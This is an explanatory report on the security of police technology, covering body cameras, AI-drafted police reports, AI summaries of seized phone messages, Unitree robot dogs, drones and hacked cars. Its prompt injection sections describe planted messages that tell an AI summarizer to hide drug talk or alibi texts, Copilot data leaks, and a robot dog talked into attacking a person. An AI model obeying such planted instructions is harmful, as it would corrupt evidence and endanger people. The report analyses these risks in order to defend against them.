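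### Body cameras without signatures

Josh Mitchell, a consultant at the security company Nuix, tested body cameras from five makers and presented the results at a hacker conference in August 2018. Four of them, from Vievu, Patrol Eyes, Fire Cam and CeeSc, let him delete footage, or download it, edit it and put it back without leaving a trace, according to Privacy International's *Security flaws in police body cameras place footage at risk*. An attacker could also track the location of all five cameras, including the one from Digital Ally, or change the software that controlled them.

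Some of the cameras ran their own poorly secured Wi-Fi networks, and many used default logins. Many also broadcast their make, model and a unique number without encryption. Sophos News (2018) reports Mitchell's warning that someone with a powerful directional antenna could use these signals to follow an officer or detect several officers gathering for a raid. Suspects who knew a raid was coming could destroy evidence or arm themselves and wait for the officers.

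Mitchell also described how an attacker could place a malicious file on a camera over Wi-Fi, which could then infect the police network when the officer connected the camera at the station. Seized phones pose a similar risk, because a computer has to read the data on them too.

The edits left no trace because many of the cameras did not add a digital signature to their video. To sign a recording, a camera calculates a short number, called a hash, from the whole file and processes it with a secret key that never leaves the device. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the file, and the check fails if someone has changed even a single frame.

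Signing recordings cannot show that one is missing unless the camera numbers them in sequence. The cameras in Mitchell's tests also did not check that new firmware came from the manufacturer. An attacker who installed altered firmware on a camera could make it sign forged video, so a manufacturer has to protect the firmware and the signing key as well as the footage.

The security firm Pen Test Partners recommends both signing and encrypting police camera footage. Encryption keeps a thief from watching the footage, but if a whole fleet of cameras shares one secret key, a thief who recovers it from one camera could unlock the footage from all of them. The firm prefers cameras that hold only a public key, which can lock footage but not unlock it, while the key that unlocks it stays at a central location. This design avoids the weakness of the Flock camera that hackers took from its pole in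 2026, which held a key that opened its own recordings.

Mitchell reported the flaws to the manufacturers and worked with them on repairs. Vievu later said its software had become harder to hack, according to Quartz's *Exploding body-camera maker says its software is now less hackable*. The five makers were only part of the market, since a 2016 survey cited in DEF CON's *Ridealong Adventures* (2018) counted 60 models made for police. A department can check whether its own cameras sign video by changing one frame of a test recording and seeing whether the evidence system accepts it.

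After upload, the police also need an audit log of who opened, copied or changed each file. Each log entry can include a hash of the previous entry, so that removing or changing an entry leaves a mismatch that exposes the tampering.

### How software drafts a police report

Draft One, a product of the American company Axon, writes police reports from body camera sound. It uses a version of the model behind ChatGPT and does not process the video, according to EFF. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process:

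1. The officer stops recording. The camera uploads the audio automatically, and other software transcribes it.
2. Five minutes later the officer can request a draft. The officer chooses the recordings and enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether anyone was arrested.
3. The program suggests details to add, and the officer can type or dictate notes.
4. The model writes a narrative of about 200 to 800 words, with bracketed gaps where the audio lacked information.
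5. The officer edits it, fills the gaps and types his name under a statement that the report is accurate.

Because the model has no visual input, Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they are doing and to repeat what people tell them. The report depends heavily on what the microphone picks up.

Axon offers several safeguards, but a department can turn most of them off. By default the program won't write reports about felonies or arrests. An officer could get around this restriction by entering a different type of incident, though the audit log would show the change. Another setting inserts absurd sentences, such as one about an international spy network of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them.

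A department can also require officers to change between 10 and 40 percent of the words in a draft. Moving words counts as changing them, so with a 10 percent minimum, an officer could meet the requirement for a 400-word draft by moving two 20-word sentences, without correcting anything.

By default, when a department creates a new type of user account, its users can read transcripts and generate drafts but can't watch the recordings until an administrator allows it. This also makes checking harder, because an officer with such an account could check the draft only against the transcript, and any mistake in the transcript would appear in both.

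### The officer who turned into a frog

*How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* (FOX 13 News, December 2025) describes an AI-written police report in which an officer in Heber City, Utah, turned into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel explained that the software had picked up dialogue from the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports," he said.

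The story spread widely, including through Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026), but its details are uncertain. In late October, before Heber City began its own trial, police chief Parker Sever told the city council a very similar story about another department. According to The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), he had heard it from his son-in-law, an officer in West Jordan, and said he had read the report. In his version, the film was something like "Harry Potter", and there was also a magic book that granted wishes.

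These may be two incidents, but it seems more likely that the location of a single incident changed from West Jordan to Heber City as people retold the story. It is also unclear which program made the error. Heber City tested both Draft One and a rival called Code Four. Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog Is Making* attributes the error to Draft One, whereas FOX 13 didn't name the program. In both versions, the error occurred because the software treated film dialogue as part of the incident.

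Someone could exploit the same weakness on purpose. During a call about a domestic dispute, a man in the next room could play a recording of a woman shouting that she will fetch a knife. The transcript might attribute the words to his wife, and the draft report could describe a threat she never made. Officers will notice a frog in a report, but they could miss a false threat because it would fit the rest of the account. If the officer signs the draft, the wife could face a charge.

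This trick needs only false information, and the software works as designed. With prompt injection, the speaker would go further and try to give the model an instruction. The frog story shows that background speech can reach a draft, but not that the model would follow a command from someone in the room. That depends on how the vendor separates the transcript from the instructions it gives the model.

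Code Four also analyzes the video, which might help it recognize that a voice comes from a television. But a program that analyzes video can also read words on a sign or a T-shirt, which gives an attacker a second way to influence the model.

The software can also misquote people who have no wish to deceive. EFF gives the example of someone who says "yeah" to show he is listening, which the software could record as agreement or a confession. David Ferguson, who heads an association of Utah defense lawyers, told The Park Record that software may misinterpret accents and slang, so errors could fall more heavily on minorities. Axon reported that its tests of Draft One found no statistically significant racial difference in completeness, consistency or severity of wording. It promised a fuller account in April 2024, but the newspaper could not find one.

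Ferguson also fears that a draft can change what an officer remembers. An officer who reads about a threat in the draft may later recall hearing it and sincerely testify to it. The testimony would then seem to confirm the report independently, even though the report was its source.

Sever expects supervisors and records staff to catch faulty reports, but they weren't at the scene, and a plausible falsehood gives them no reason to watch the video. Time pressure also discourages careful checking. The sheriff's office in neighboring Summit County tested Draft One with the absurd-sentence safeguard switched on, found it saved less time than hoped, and stopped using it after the trial. Heber City had left that safeguard off, and Sever did not know it existed. His department kept using AI to write reports, and in KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026), he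 said a report that once took an hour now takes about ten minutes.

### The missing first draft

In July 2025 an EFF investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals found that Draft One did not keep the text it generated. Officers using another company's records system copied the edited draft into it, and the original disappeared when they closed the window. The audit log recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words came from the model.

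Axon had already explained the choice to police customers. "So we don't store the original draft and that's by design," its product manager for generative AI said at a public discussion, adding that the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon representative argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every draft. The comparison is weak because the officer would have written all of those drafts. With Draft One, a court may need to know whether a sentence came from the officer who was there or from the software.

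Suppose a signed report attributes a threat heard on a television to someone at the scene. If the software's first draft includes the threat, the software probably made the mistake and the officer missed it. If the draft doesn't include it, the officer added it. Without that draft, an officer who added the threat can blame the software, and an officer who only missed the mistake can't prove that the software made it.

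EFF also found that some departments could not tell which reports involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from a few months, but only because each one included a disclosure that the office could search for.

Axon has since changed some of this. Its 2026 guide describes a report that lists Draft One use across a department. It also describes an option to keep original drafts, which the company planned to release in December 2025. The option is off by default and saves only the first version, not the officer's later edits.

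Even a saved first draft doesn't show which claims came from the officer. Notes that an officer types or dictates before the model starts writing go into the draft, but Axon doesn't store them. The log shows only that the officer added something. An officer could enter a false claim as a note, let the software include it in the report, and later point to the saved draft as proof that the AI had made it up.

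### California's law on AI-written reports

The new option responds to laws such as California's SB 524, enacted on October 10, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). The law, now section 13663 of the California Penal Code, requires a police report written wholly or partly with AI to name the program and carry a prominent disclosure. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true.

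The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report. It must also keep a record of who used the AI and which recordings went into it. Vendors may not sell the material or share it for their own purposes, though they may use it to improve accuracy and reduce bias.

Californian departments that use Draft One therefore have to turn on draft storage. A related setting deletes a draft along with the video it was based on. If a department keeps video for two years and reports for ten, that setting would delete the draft eight years too early. Axon warns departments in this position not to use it.

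SB 524 also provides that a draft does not count as the officer's statement. This is fair to an officer who corrects a false draft, because a defense lawyer can't easily present the correction as a change of story. But the law does not require anyone to test whether background speech can cause errors in a draft, or to save the notes an officer enters into the software.

Utah passed a weaker law in 2025, which requires a disclaimer and a statement that the officer has checked the report, according to EFF. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, went further than either state by refusing to accept any police narrative written with AI.

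### Language models that read seized messages

A phone can hold far more messages than a detective has time to read, so vendors now offer language models that search and summarize them. Cellebrite announced such features for chat messages in 2025. These tools bring back the problem that Signal exposed, because the model has to process text that a suspect, or anyone who has messaged the suspect, may have written to manipulate its output.

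A gang member might send each of his contacts a long message that includes an instruction to describe any talk of deliveries as being about food. If police later seize one of those phones and the model summarizing its messages follows the instruction, the summary could leave out a drug deal. The phone's owner might not know the instruction was there. A planted message could also hurt an innocent person, for instance by making the model leave out the texts that give him an alibi.

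Cellebrite's programmers could repair the code that misread Signal's file. Prompt injection does not depend on such a coding mistake, because the planted text is ordinary language that the model is supposed to read. However, Signal's attack could have changed the extracted data itself. A planted instruction cannot do that if the model can only read the messages, so a detective who doubts an AI summary can still check the originals.

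Similar attacks have worked on office software. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's email and files. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. People outside security research have also used hidden instructions. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with concealed instructions for AI reviewers to praise them, some in white text on a white background. Nikkei's finding shows that such text is easy to plant, but not how often it worked.

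Police can make a summary easier to check by requiring the software to link each claim to the message it came from. This exposes invented claims but not omissions, because a missing message has no link to follow. Spot checks are also weak against a small, targeted omission. Suppose a phone holds 50,000 messages, the tool flags 200, and a planted instruction makes it skip 20 relevant ones. A detective who reads 500 of the unflagged messages at random has only about an 18 percent chance of seeing any of the 20. Reaching 95 percent would require reading about 6,900.

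An ordinary keyword search costs much less and can't follow instructions, so detectives should run one alongside the model. It would miss code words that a model might understand, but it could find the planted instruction if detectives search for phrases addressed to an AI. The defense should get the full extraction as well as the summary, since the defendant is more likely than the police to know which conversation is missing from the summary.

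## Police robots and drones that can be taken over

A robot acts on a false command before anyone can check it, whereas a detective who doubts an AI summary can go back to the original messages. Police send robots and drones into places where an officer might get shot. An attacker who controls one could spy through its cameras, disable it when officers need it, or injure someone. Researchers have demonstrated the spying and disabling on robots sold to police and security forces, and in 2026 they showed a robot dog attacking a person. No outsider is publicly known to have taken over a police robot on duty.

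### Why police buy Unitree robots

The Chinese company Unitree claims 60 percent of the world's sales of four-legged robots. Its robots appeal to police mainly because of their low price. Police in Topeka, Kansas, paid $5,360 for their first Unitree dog in 2025 and $4,625.50 each for two more, according to The Wire China's *While Politicians Fret, Unitree Is Selling Robots Across America*. In 2023, the Los Angeles police received a donation of Spot, a robot dog from the American company Boston Dynamics. It was priced at $277,918. TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* reported an even higher price in November 2026.

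Topeka police send the robots in ahead of officers, for example when a suspect has barricaded himself. A police spokesman told The Wire China that rivals such as Boston Dynamics had "a much better overall product" that his department couldn't afford. Police in Pullman, Washington, and Port St. Lucie, Florida, have also bought Unitree robot dogs.

In Britain, Nottinghamshire Police planned a three-month trial of a robot dog with a loudspeaker and cameras that detect people and weapons, according to the BBC's *Police test robot dog for potential UK rollout*. Biometric Update's *UK police force to test robot dog equipped with AI analytics* lists armed sieges, hostage negotiations and building searches among the training scenarios. The robot was a Unitree Go2. Andreas Makris, a security researcher who had found a way to take over that model, says he tried to warn the force before publishing his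 findings but got no answer.

### One key for every robot

The owner of a new Unitree robot connects it to Wi-Fi by sending the network's name and password from a phone over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. The robot encrypts this exchange, but Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that Unitree had built the same keys into every robot, so anyone who extracted them from one could pose as the owner of any other. The software also didn't check the network name and password for hidden commands, and it ran any they contained with root access.

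An attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of a Unitree robot without knowing its owner's password. Researchers disclosed the flaw on September 20, 2025, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The flaw was so widespread because all of Unitree's models use firmware derived from the same code, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency. *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, a December 2025 study, also found a built-in key in the Go2.

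Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only rebooted the robot. Even a reboot could matter during a siege, when officers may be relying on the robot's camera to see whether a suspect has a gun. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could also install hidden software that copied the robot's data and blocked firmware updates.

A hijacked robot could also search for nearby Unitree robots and infect them over Bluetooth. The infection would probably spread slowly among police robots, since most departments own only a few, so a warehouse would be a better target. One Texas distributor tests imported Unitree robots before reselling them, and at such a site a single infected robot could in principle reach many others before customers received them. Nobody has reported such an outbreak.

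### What the G1 sends to outside servers

Police also have to consider what data a robot sends to its manufacturer when nobody has hacked it. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (September 2025), Mayoral-Vilches recorded ten minutes of traffic from a Unitree G1 to two outside servers. The robot sent reports every five minutes on its battery, joints, orientation and running programs. He found no notice to the user and no way to opt out.

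His abstract goes further and lists "audio, visual, spatial, and actuator data" among the information sent. But a companion paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), acknowledges that the researchers' limited inspection couldn't confirm that the robot sent out sound or pictures. They had found microphones, cameras and software that could do so. The amount of data recorded also argues against live video:

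- Main server: 187,378 bytes × 8 ÷ 600 seconds = about 2,500 bits per second
- Second server: 27,301 bytes × 8 ÷ 600 seconds = about 360 bits per second

Mayoral-Vilches reports a rate of 1.03 megabits per second to the main server, but his own byte count implies a rate about 400 times lower. Live video normally needs at least a hundred times that lower rate. The byte count doesn't settle what the G1 transmitted, because its voice assistant used a separate connection that could carry transcripts of conversations.

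The Wire China reported that Unitree sends audio and visual data to China. The company said it doesn't obtain "private or sensitive data" without the user's authorization. The study examined a humanoid, while the police forces named here chose robot dogs, so it doesn't show what Unitree's Go2 dog sends. But even a battery report shows that a robot is switched on, which could reveal that a police operation has begun.

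The researchers also ran an AI agent on the G1's computer. The agent mapped the robot's connections and prepared an attack on Unitree's servers, but the researchers stopped before using the robot's credentials to log in. If a hijacked robot were on a police force's internal network, an intruder could use it in the same way to look for weaknesses in police computers.

### The state of the fixes

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025, but the company stopped replying in July. They had already found a hidden remote connection in an older model, the Go1. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that anyone who found the connection's public web interface could see the robots' locations and watch live video from those that were online. After the September disclosure, Unitree said it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would release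 them soon. GCVE's record *CVE-2025-35027* lists G1 firmware up to version 1.4.4 as vulnerable.

In February 2026, *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) described two more flaws that let an attacker run code on a Go2. That August, Laflamme disclosed another two in the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. One attack began over Bluetooth and exploited a mistake in Unitree's cloud service, which gave a robot's secret key to any account holder without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme used it to spread an infection between two robots in the same room, demonstrating a kind of spread that had previously only been predicted.

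Unitree fixed the cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published, blocking the attack as he demonstrated it. Someone who already had a robot's key could still use the remaining flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Firmware released on September 1 reportedly blocks the rest of the attack, though Laflamme hasn't tested it. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that he received $6,700 in rewards and praised Unitree's security team for its quick response. The company handled this better than in 2025, when it had stopped answering researchers.

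On October 24, 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed a critical flaw in Go2 firmware versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity. Nobody was known to have exploited it. A police department that updated its robot dogs after the 2025 disclosure but hasn't done so since could have this flaw. Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network.

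### American robots and the ban on foreign ones

Robots made outside China can be just as vulnerable. Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a robot dog from the American company Ghost Robotics. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes three flaws disclosed in July. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE knew of no fix.

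Spot has a better reputation for security. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of robot dogs, reports large differences between manufacturers and says the field widely treats Spot as the benchmark. Topeka may therefore have saved money partly by choosing a less secure robot, although a reputation is weaker evidence than a published test.

Repairs are slow across the industry. In December 2026 a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference released a database of known flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., it contained 255 records specific to robots, only 127 of which had a confirmed fix. The group itself estimated that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but this is not a count of attacks.

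The US government has focused on where robots are made. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment, added all foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of national security risks. The FCC (2026) cited a government finding that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" such robots or use them to watch Americans. The category covers mobile robots such as humanoids and robot dogs (Constantin, 2026, *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears*). New foreign models can't get approval unless the Department of War exempts them.

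The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that companies can still import and sell models that already have approval, and customers can keep using them. The rule therefore blocks a redesigned and possibly safer Unitree robot dog while leaving older ones on the market. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* reports that approved robots are allowed to receive security updates until at least January 1, 2029. If the government doesn't extend that date, departments could end up with working robots whose security flaws nobody is allowed to fix.

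### How police drones can fail

Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018, an approach known as "drone as first responder". A drone takes off from a rooftop or docking station and often reaches the address before a patrol car. A pilot at a police building controls it and describes the scene to officers, who can also watch the video on their phones. The drone needs satellite navigation to find the address and a radio or cellular link to carry commands and video.

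Researchers have attacked both robots and drones. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas sent false GPS signals to a small helicopter drone hovering over a test range. The drone's software calculated that it was rising, so it descended, and a safety pilot had to take control to prevent a crash. In 2016 Nils Rodday showed that he could take over a quadcopter that cost tens of thousands of dollars and that police and fire departments used. One of its wireless links used an outdated form of Wi-Fi encryption, and another had no encryption.

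In 2023 German researchers reported that drone models from the Chinese company DJI broadcast their own position and their pilot's without encryption. They also found software flaws that could let an attacker crash some drones in flight. DJI fixed those flaws before the researchers published their findings. An armed suspect could use the pilot's unencrypted position to find an officer flying a drone from the street. The risk is lower in a first responder program, where the pilot sits in a police building.

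*Jamming* requires less skill than hijacking because the attacker only has to drown out the signal. Many drones respond to a lost link by landing or flying home, so jamming is more likely to end a flight than to cause a crash. Police could still lose sight of a suspect. In 2015 a US Homeland Security official said that drug traffickers were jamming and falsifying GPS signals to interfere with surveillance drones on the border. This may be the closest known case to an attack on a police drone in service, but the evidence is mainly that official's remarks.

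In the best-documented case of a police robot being disabled, a man barricaded in a house in Barnstable, Massachusetts, shot a state police Spot robot in March 2024. The robot served its purpose, since the bullets might otherwise have hit an officer. Someone could also have disabled it without firing, by jamming or rebooting it, and officers might have mistaken the loss of contact for an ordinary malfunction.

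### The argument over Chinese drones

The Chinese company DJI has long supplied most of the drones that American police fly. US security agencies argue that Chinese law could force DJI to hand over data or help with spying. In 2020 the French security company Synacktiv found that one of DJI's Android apps could install new code without going through Google's app store. Anyone who controlled DJI's update servers could therefore have changed what the app did on a pilot's phone.

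DJI denies spying and says users decide whether to share their flight data. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested three DJI drones in 2020 and found no evidence that they sent data to China. But a test shows only how a drone behaves with its current software, and a later update could change that. Officials who object to DJI mostly fear what the company could be forced to do, and testing today's drones can't rule that out.

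On December 22, 2025, the FCC listed essentially all new foreign-made drones and their critical parts as security risks, according to Wiley Rein's *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. The government cited large gatherings such as the 2026 World Cup, as Mondaq's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Made Drones and Critical Components to the Covered List* notes. The FCC has since exempted toy drones and some models the military has cleared. It also proposed ending the import and marketing of "military-grade" foreign drones it had already approved, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

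Many police drone pilots object that American replacements cost more and work less well. In 2023, after Florida barred its agencies from using DJI drones, an Orlando police sergeant told state senators that the approved models had failed five times in a year and a half, while the department's DJI drones had not failed in five years. His figures covered a single department, but the failures happened in actual police work, whereas the evidence against DJI concerns what it could do.

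Buying American drones doesn't remove the dependence on China either. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, a large American supplier of police drones, and cut off its source of batteries. Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone. Without any hacking, China had reduced how long American police could keep a drone in the air.

### Miami-Dade's patrol car

In 2025 the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office in Florida announced a one-year trial of a self-driving patrol car called PUG. The Policing Lab, a nonprofit, developed the project, and Perrone Robotics supplied the driving technology. The car has cameras, thermal imaging and a license plate reader, and it can launch a drone. The office said the trial would cost taxpayers nothing. It began the trial by showing the car at community events.

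PUG is a vehicle that combines several of the systems in this report. A hacker might be able to watch its video, track passing cars through its plate reader or stop it on the way to a call. Taking over the steering would be more dangerous, because a car can kill a pedestrian even at moderate speed. Researchers have controlled ordinary cars remotely, but there is no publicly known attack on PUG. A deputy on board could brake, provided the brakes still responded to the pedal.

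### When the machine injures someone

Even an unarmed police robot can hurt someone. In 2016, a security robot patrolling a California shopping center knocked down a toddler and ran over his foot, with no attacker involved. A Go2 weighs much less, about 15 kilograms, but could still trip an officer on a staircase.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers demonstrated an attack they called "kinetic prompt injection" on a Go2 robot dog. They talked the robot into attacking a person, according to Antipov (2026), *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*. Prompt injection can distort a police report, but here it led to a physical action. The danger applies to robots that let a language model choose their movements. A suspect couldn't do this by talking to a robot dog that an officer steers by hand, although that robot might have the Bluetooth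 flaw.

In July 2016, a man in Dallas shot dead five police officers and then held out in a college building. Officers drove a bomb disposal robot close to him and set off an explosive it was carrying. The robot worked as its operators intended, and the explosion killed him. This was the first time American police had killed a suspect with a robot, according to *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022).

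San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use robots with explosives, but only when lives were in imminent danger and no other use of force would work. They reversed the decision a week later after protests. Oakland's police had dropped a similar proposal that October. North Dakota passed a law in 2015 that bans lethal weapons on police drones, but not less lethal ones such as tear gas or Tasers.

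In October 2022 the robot makers Boston Dynamics and Unitree, along with four other organizations, pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or support others who did. In May 2024 Chinese state television broadcast a Unitree robot dog firing a mounted rifle during a military exercise with Cambodia, according to The Wire China. Unitree says it designs its products for civilian use and does no business with military-affiliated parties. That may be true, since a buyer can mount the gun, but if so, the pledge can't prevent buyers from arming Unitree's robots after the sale.

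These policies govern when police may use force, but an attacker would ignore them. People near an unarmed robot dog may have time to step away or tip it over, but one false command is enough to detonate an explosive carried by a robot. The Vision 60's flaws also suggest that an attacker might be able to lock out the operator and prevent officers from calling off an armed robot.

A police force that armed a robot with an explosive charge could keep the trigger on a separate circuit with its own key, so that an intruder couldn't set off the charge with root access to the robot's main computer alone. But the intruder could still drive the robot toward hostages or officers, and an operator who didn't realize it had moved might then set off the charge near them.

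## Hacked cars as a comparison

Researchers have attacked cars by sending forged commands to the brakes and steering over the car's network connection, and by putting up stickers and signs that its cameras misread. The network attacks led to a large recall and an international security regulation, neither of which has a close equivalent for police AI.

### The Jeep on the highway

In July 2015 Wired described how Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek, of the security company IOActive, took over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a reporter, who had agreed to the test, was driving. They cut the transmission and later the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*.

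The attack began at Uconnect, the Jeep's touch-screen entertainment system, which had a cellular connection. Uconnect's programs exchanged messages through a service that can be set up to require authentication. eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* reports that, according to Miller, the Jeep's version did not require it. The service was also reachable from outside the car, so a stranger on the cellular network could send it commands.

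According to Microsoft (2015), Miller and Valasek then rewrote firmware in the entertainment unit, which gave them access to the controller area network (CAN) bus. This is the shared wiring over which a car's small computers exchange messages, including those for the brakes and steering. Each message is labelled by subject but normally carries no proof of who sent it, so the brake controller couldn't distinguish a forged message from a genuine one. Cameras on a closed network may similarly accept commands from anyone who gets inside. The attackers could turn the Jeep's steering wheel only while it was in reverse.

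In 2013 the same team had attacked a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius, but with computers plugged into the dashboard. Valasek and Miller (2015) recall in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* that critics widely dismissed such attacks because they required physical access. Flock made a similar argument about its cameras ten years later.

Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's maker, already knew about the weakness. Its American subsidiary, FCA US (2015), told the regulator that an outside firm's penetration test had found the flaw in January 2014. Engineers had left a communications port open by mistake, and the radio's firewall let in outside devices by default. Older cars got no fix until July 2015, eighteen months after the test.

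### Recalling 1.4 million vehicles

Miller and Valasek estimated that as many as 471,000 vehicles on the road were vulnerable, according to Fortune (2015). The recall that followed within days covered about 1.4 million. Matthews (2015), in *Jeep Hack*, cites a report that Fiat Chrysler announced the recall under government pressure, and notes that it applied only to vehicles in the United States.

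The cellular carrier had closed the port on its network on July 22, the day before FCA US filed the recall. FCA US said this immediately ended the long-range danger, according to *ODI RESUME* (2015), a case summary by the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Removing the short-range flaws required new software in each car. FCA US mailed owners a USB drive with the update, which they could also download or get from a dealer.

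FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) did not concede that the cars had a defect. But the company's letter to owners, *IMPORTANT SAFETY RECALL*, stated that it had decided that a safety defect existed. Federal rules require carmakers to use that sentence.

The rules also require progress reports. By October 2015 the company had dealt with 38 percent of the recalled vehicles. By July 2017 it had dealt with 1,397,612 of 1,416,832, or 98.6 percent, according to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). The count includes cars that turned out to need no repair.

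NHTSA also checked whether the remedy worked and whether other vehicles had the same radios. Fiat Chrysler added 7,810 Jeep Renegades to the recall that August. The NHTSA *ODI RESUME* that closed the inquiry in January 2016 concluded that the measures appeared to have removed the flaws that allowed remote hacking. The scrutiny was needed because the government had recently accused the company of mishandling 23 other recalls covering more than 11 million vehicles.

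### Stickers on signs and roads

An attacker can mislead a car's camera without connecting to the car. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their image-recognition software misclassified it as a 45-mph speed limit sign. It made this mistake in every laboratory picture and in 84.8 percent of the video frames filmed from a moving car. Their method, called RP2, searches for one pattern that works from many distances and angles. But the researchers knew the inner workings of the model they attacked, and that model wasn't driving the car.

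A year later Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, tested a Tesla. Its Autopilot software recognized broken or partly hidden lane lines well. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, three inconspicuous stickers on the road still steered the car into the opposing lane. The software's ability to recognize imperfect lines may have made it more likely to mistake the stickers for a real one.

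The lab also used the network route. According to the abstract Schneier reproduced in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, it had root access to the Autopilot computer and controlled the steering remotely. Tesla fixed that flaw, MIT Technology Review reported, but called the lane attack unrealistic because a driver can take over at any time. Tesla also dismissed a test in which the lab set off the automatic wipers by showing the camera images of water on a television. "This is not a real-world situation that drivers would face," the company told Electrek. That objection is fair for the television, but stickers on a road are easy to place, and a driver who trusts Autopilot may react too late. Keen Lab demonstrated that the lane attack was possible but did not show how often it would succeed on ordinary roads.

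### Why many sign attacks fail on commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented in 2025) tested published attacks on four car models from leading brands in the United States. The researchers printed stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25-mph signs from the cars' software. Because that software is secret, they calculated each pattern on two publicly available AI models, using a version of RP2 and two later methods. They then drove each car past the signs at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure.

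Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and practice model, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the stop sign recognition of a single car model, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent. In the original papers, patterns calculated on one model had worked on other models 51.6 percent of the time on average.

One explanation is what Wang and colleagues call *spatial memorization*. Three of the four cars stored a sign as soon as they detected it and kept it until they had passed its position. When the researchers showed these cars a sign for one second and then removed it, the software still had it in memory a minute later. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the software might detect the sign, whereas a fake sign only has to be detected once.

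Suppose the software gets ten independent chances to detect a sign. A sticker that hides a real sign 90 percent of the time at each chance, and a fake sign that fools the software 10 percent of the time at each chance, would have these overall success rates:

- Hiding the real sign throughout: 0.9^10 = 35 percent
- Making the fake sign register at least once: 1 − 0.9^10 = 65 percent

The weaker attack succeeds nearly twice as often. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for this memory, some success rates reported as roughly 50 to 90 percent fell to 6.6 percent or less, even when the attacker knew the model.

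Memory can't be the whole explanation, however, because the car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, and the only car that failed had it. Another reason is probably that the cars' secret models differ too much from those the researchers used to calculate their patterns. The low speed may also have helped the cars, since at 5 miles per hour a camera has about 22 seconds to detect a sign 50 meters away, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 miles per hour.

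The same reasoning applies to live face recognition if the system raises an alert whenever a single frame passes the threshold. A printed pattern would have to hide a wanted person in every frame, while a false match in one frame would be enough to flag an innocent passer-by.

Newer defenses help, though the tests are small. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested models on photographs of a real 35-mph sign with two printed bars on it, taken from up to 4.6 meters away. Ordinary models read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and models trained with the new method did so in 12. The paper didn't test bars designed to fool the defended model.

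### Signs that give orders

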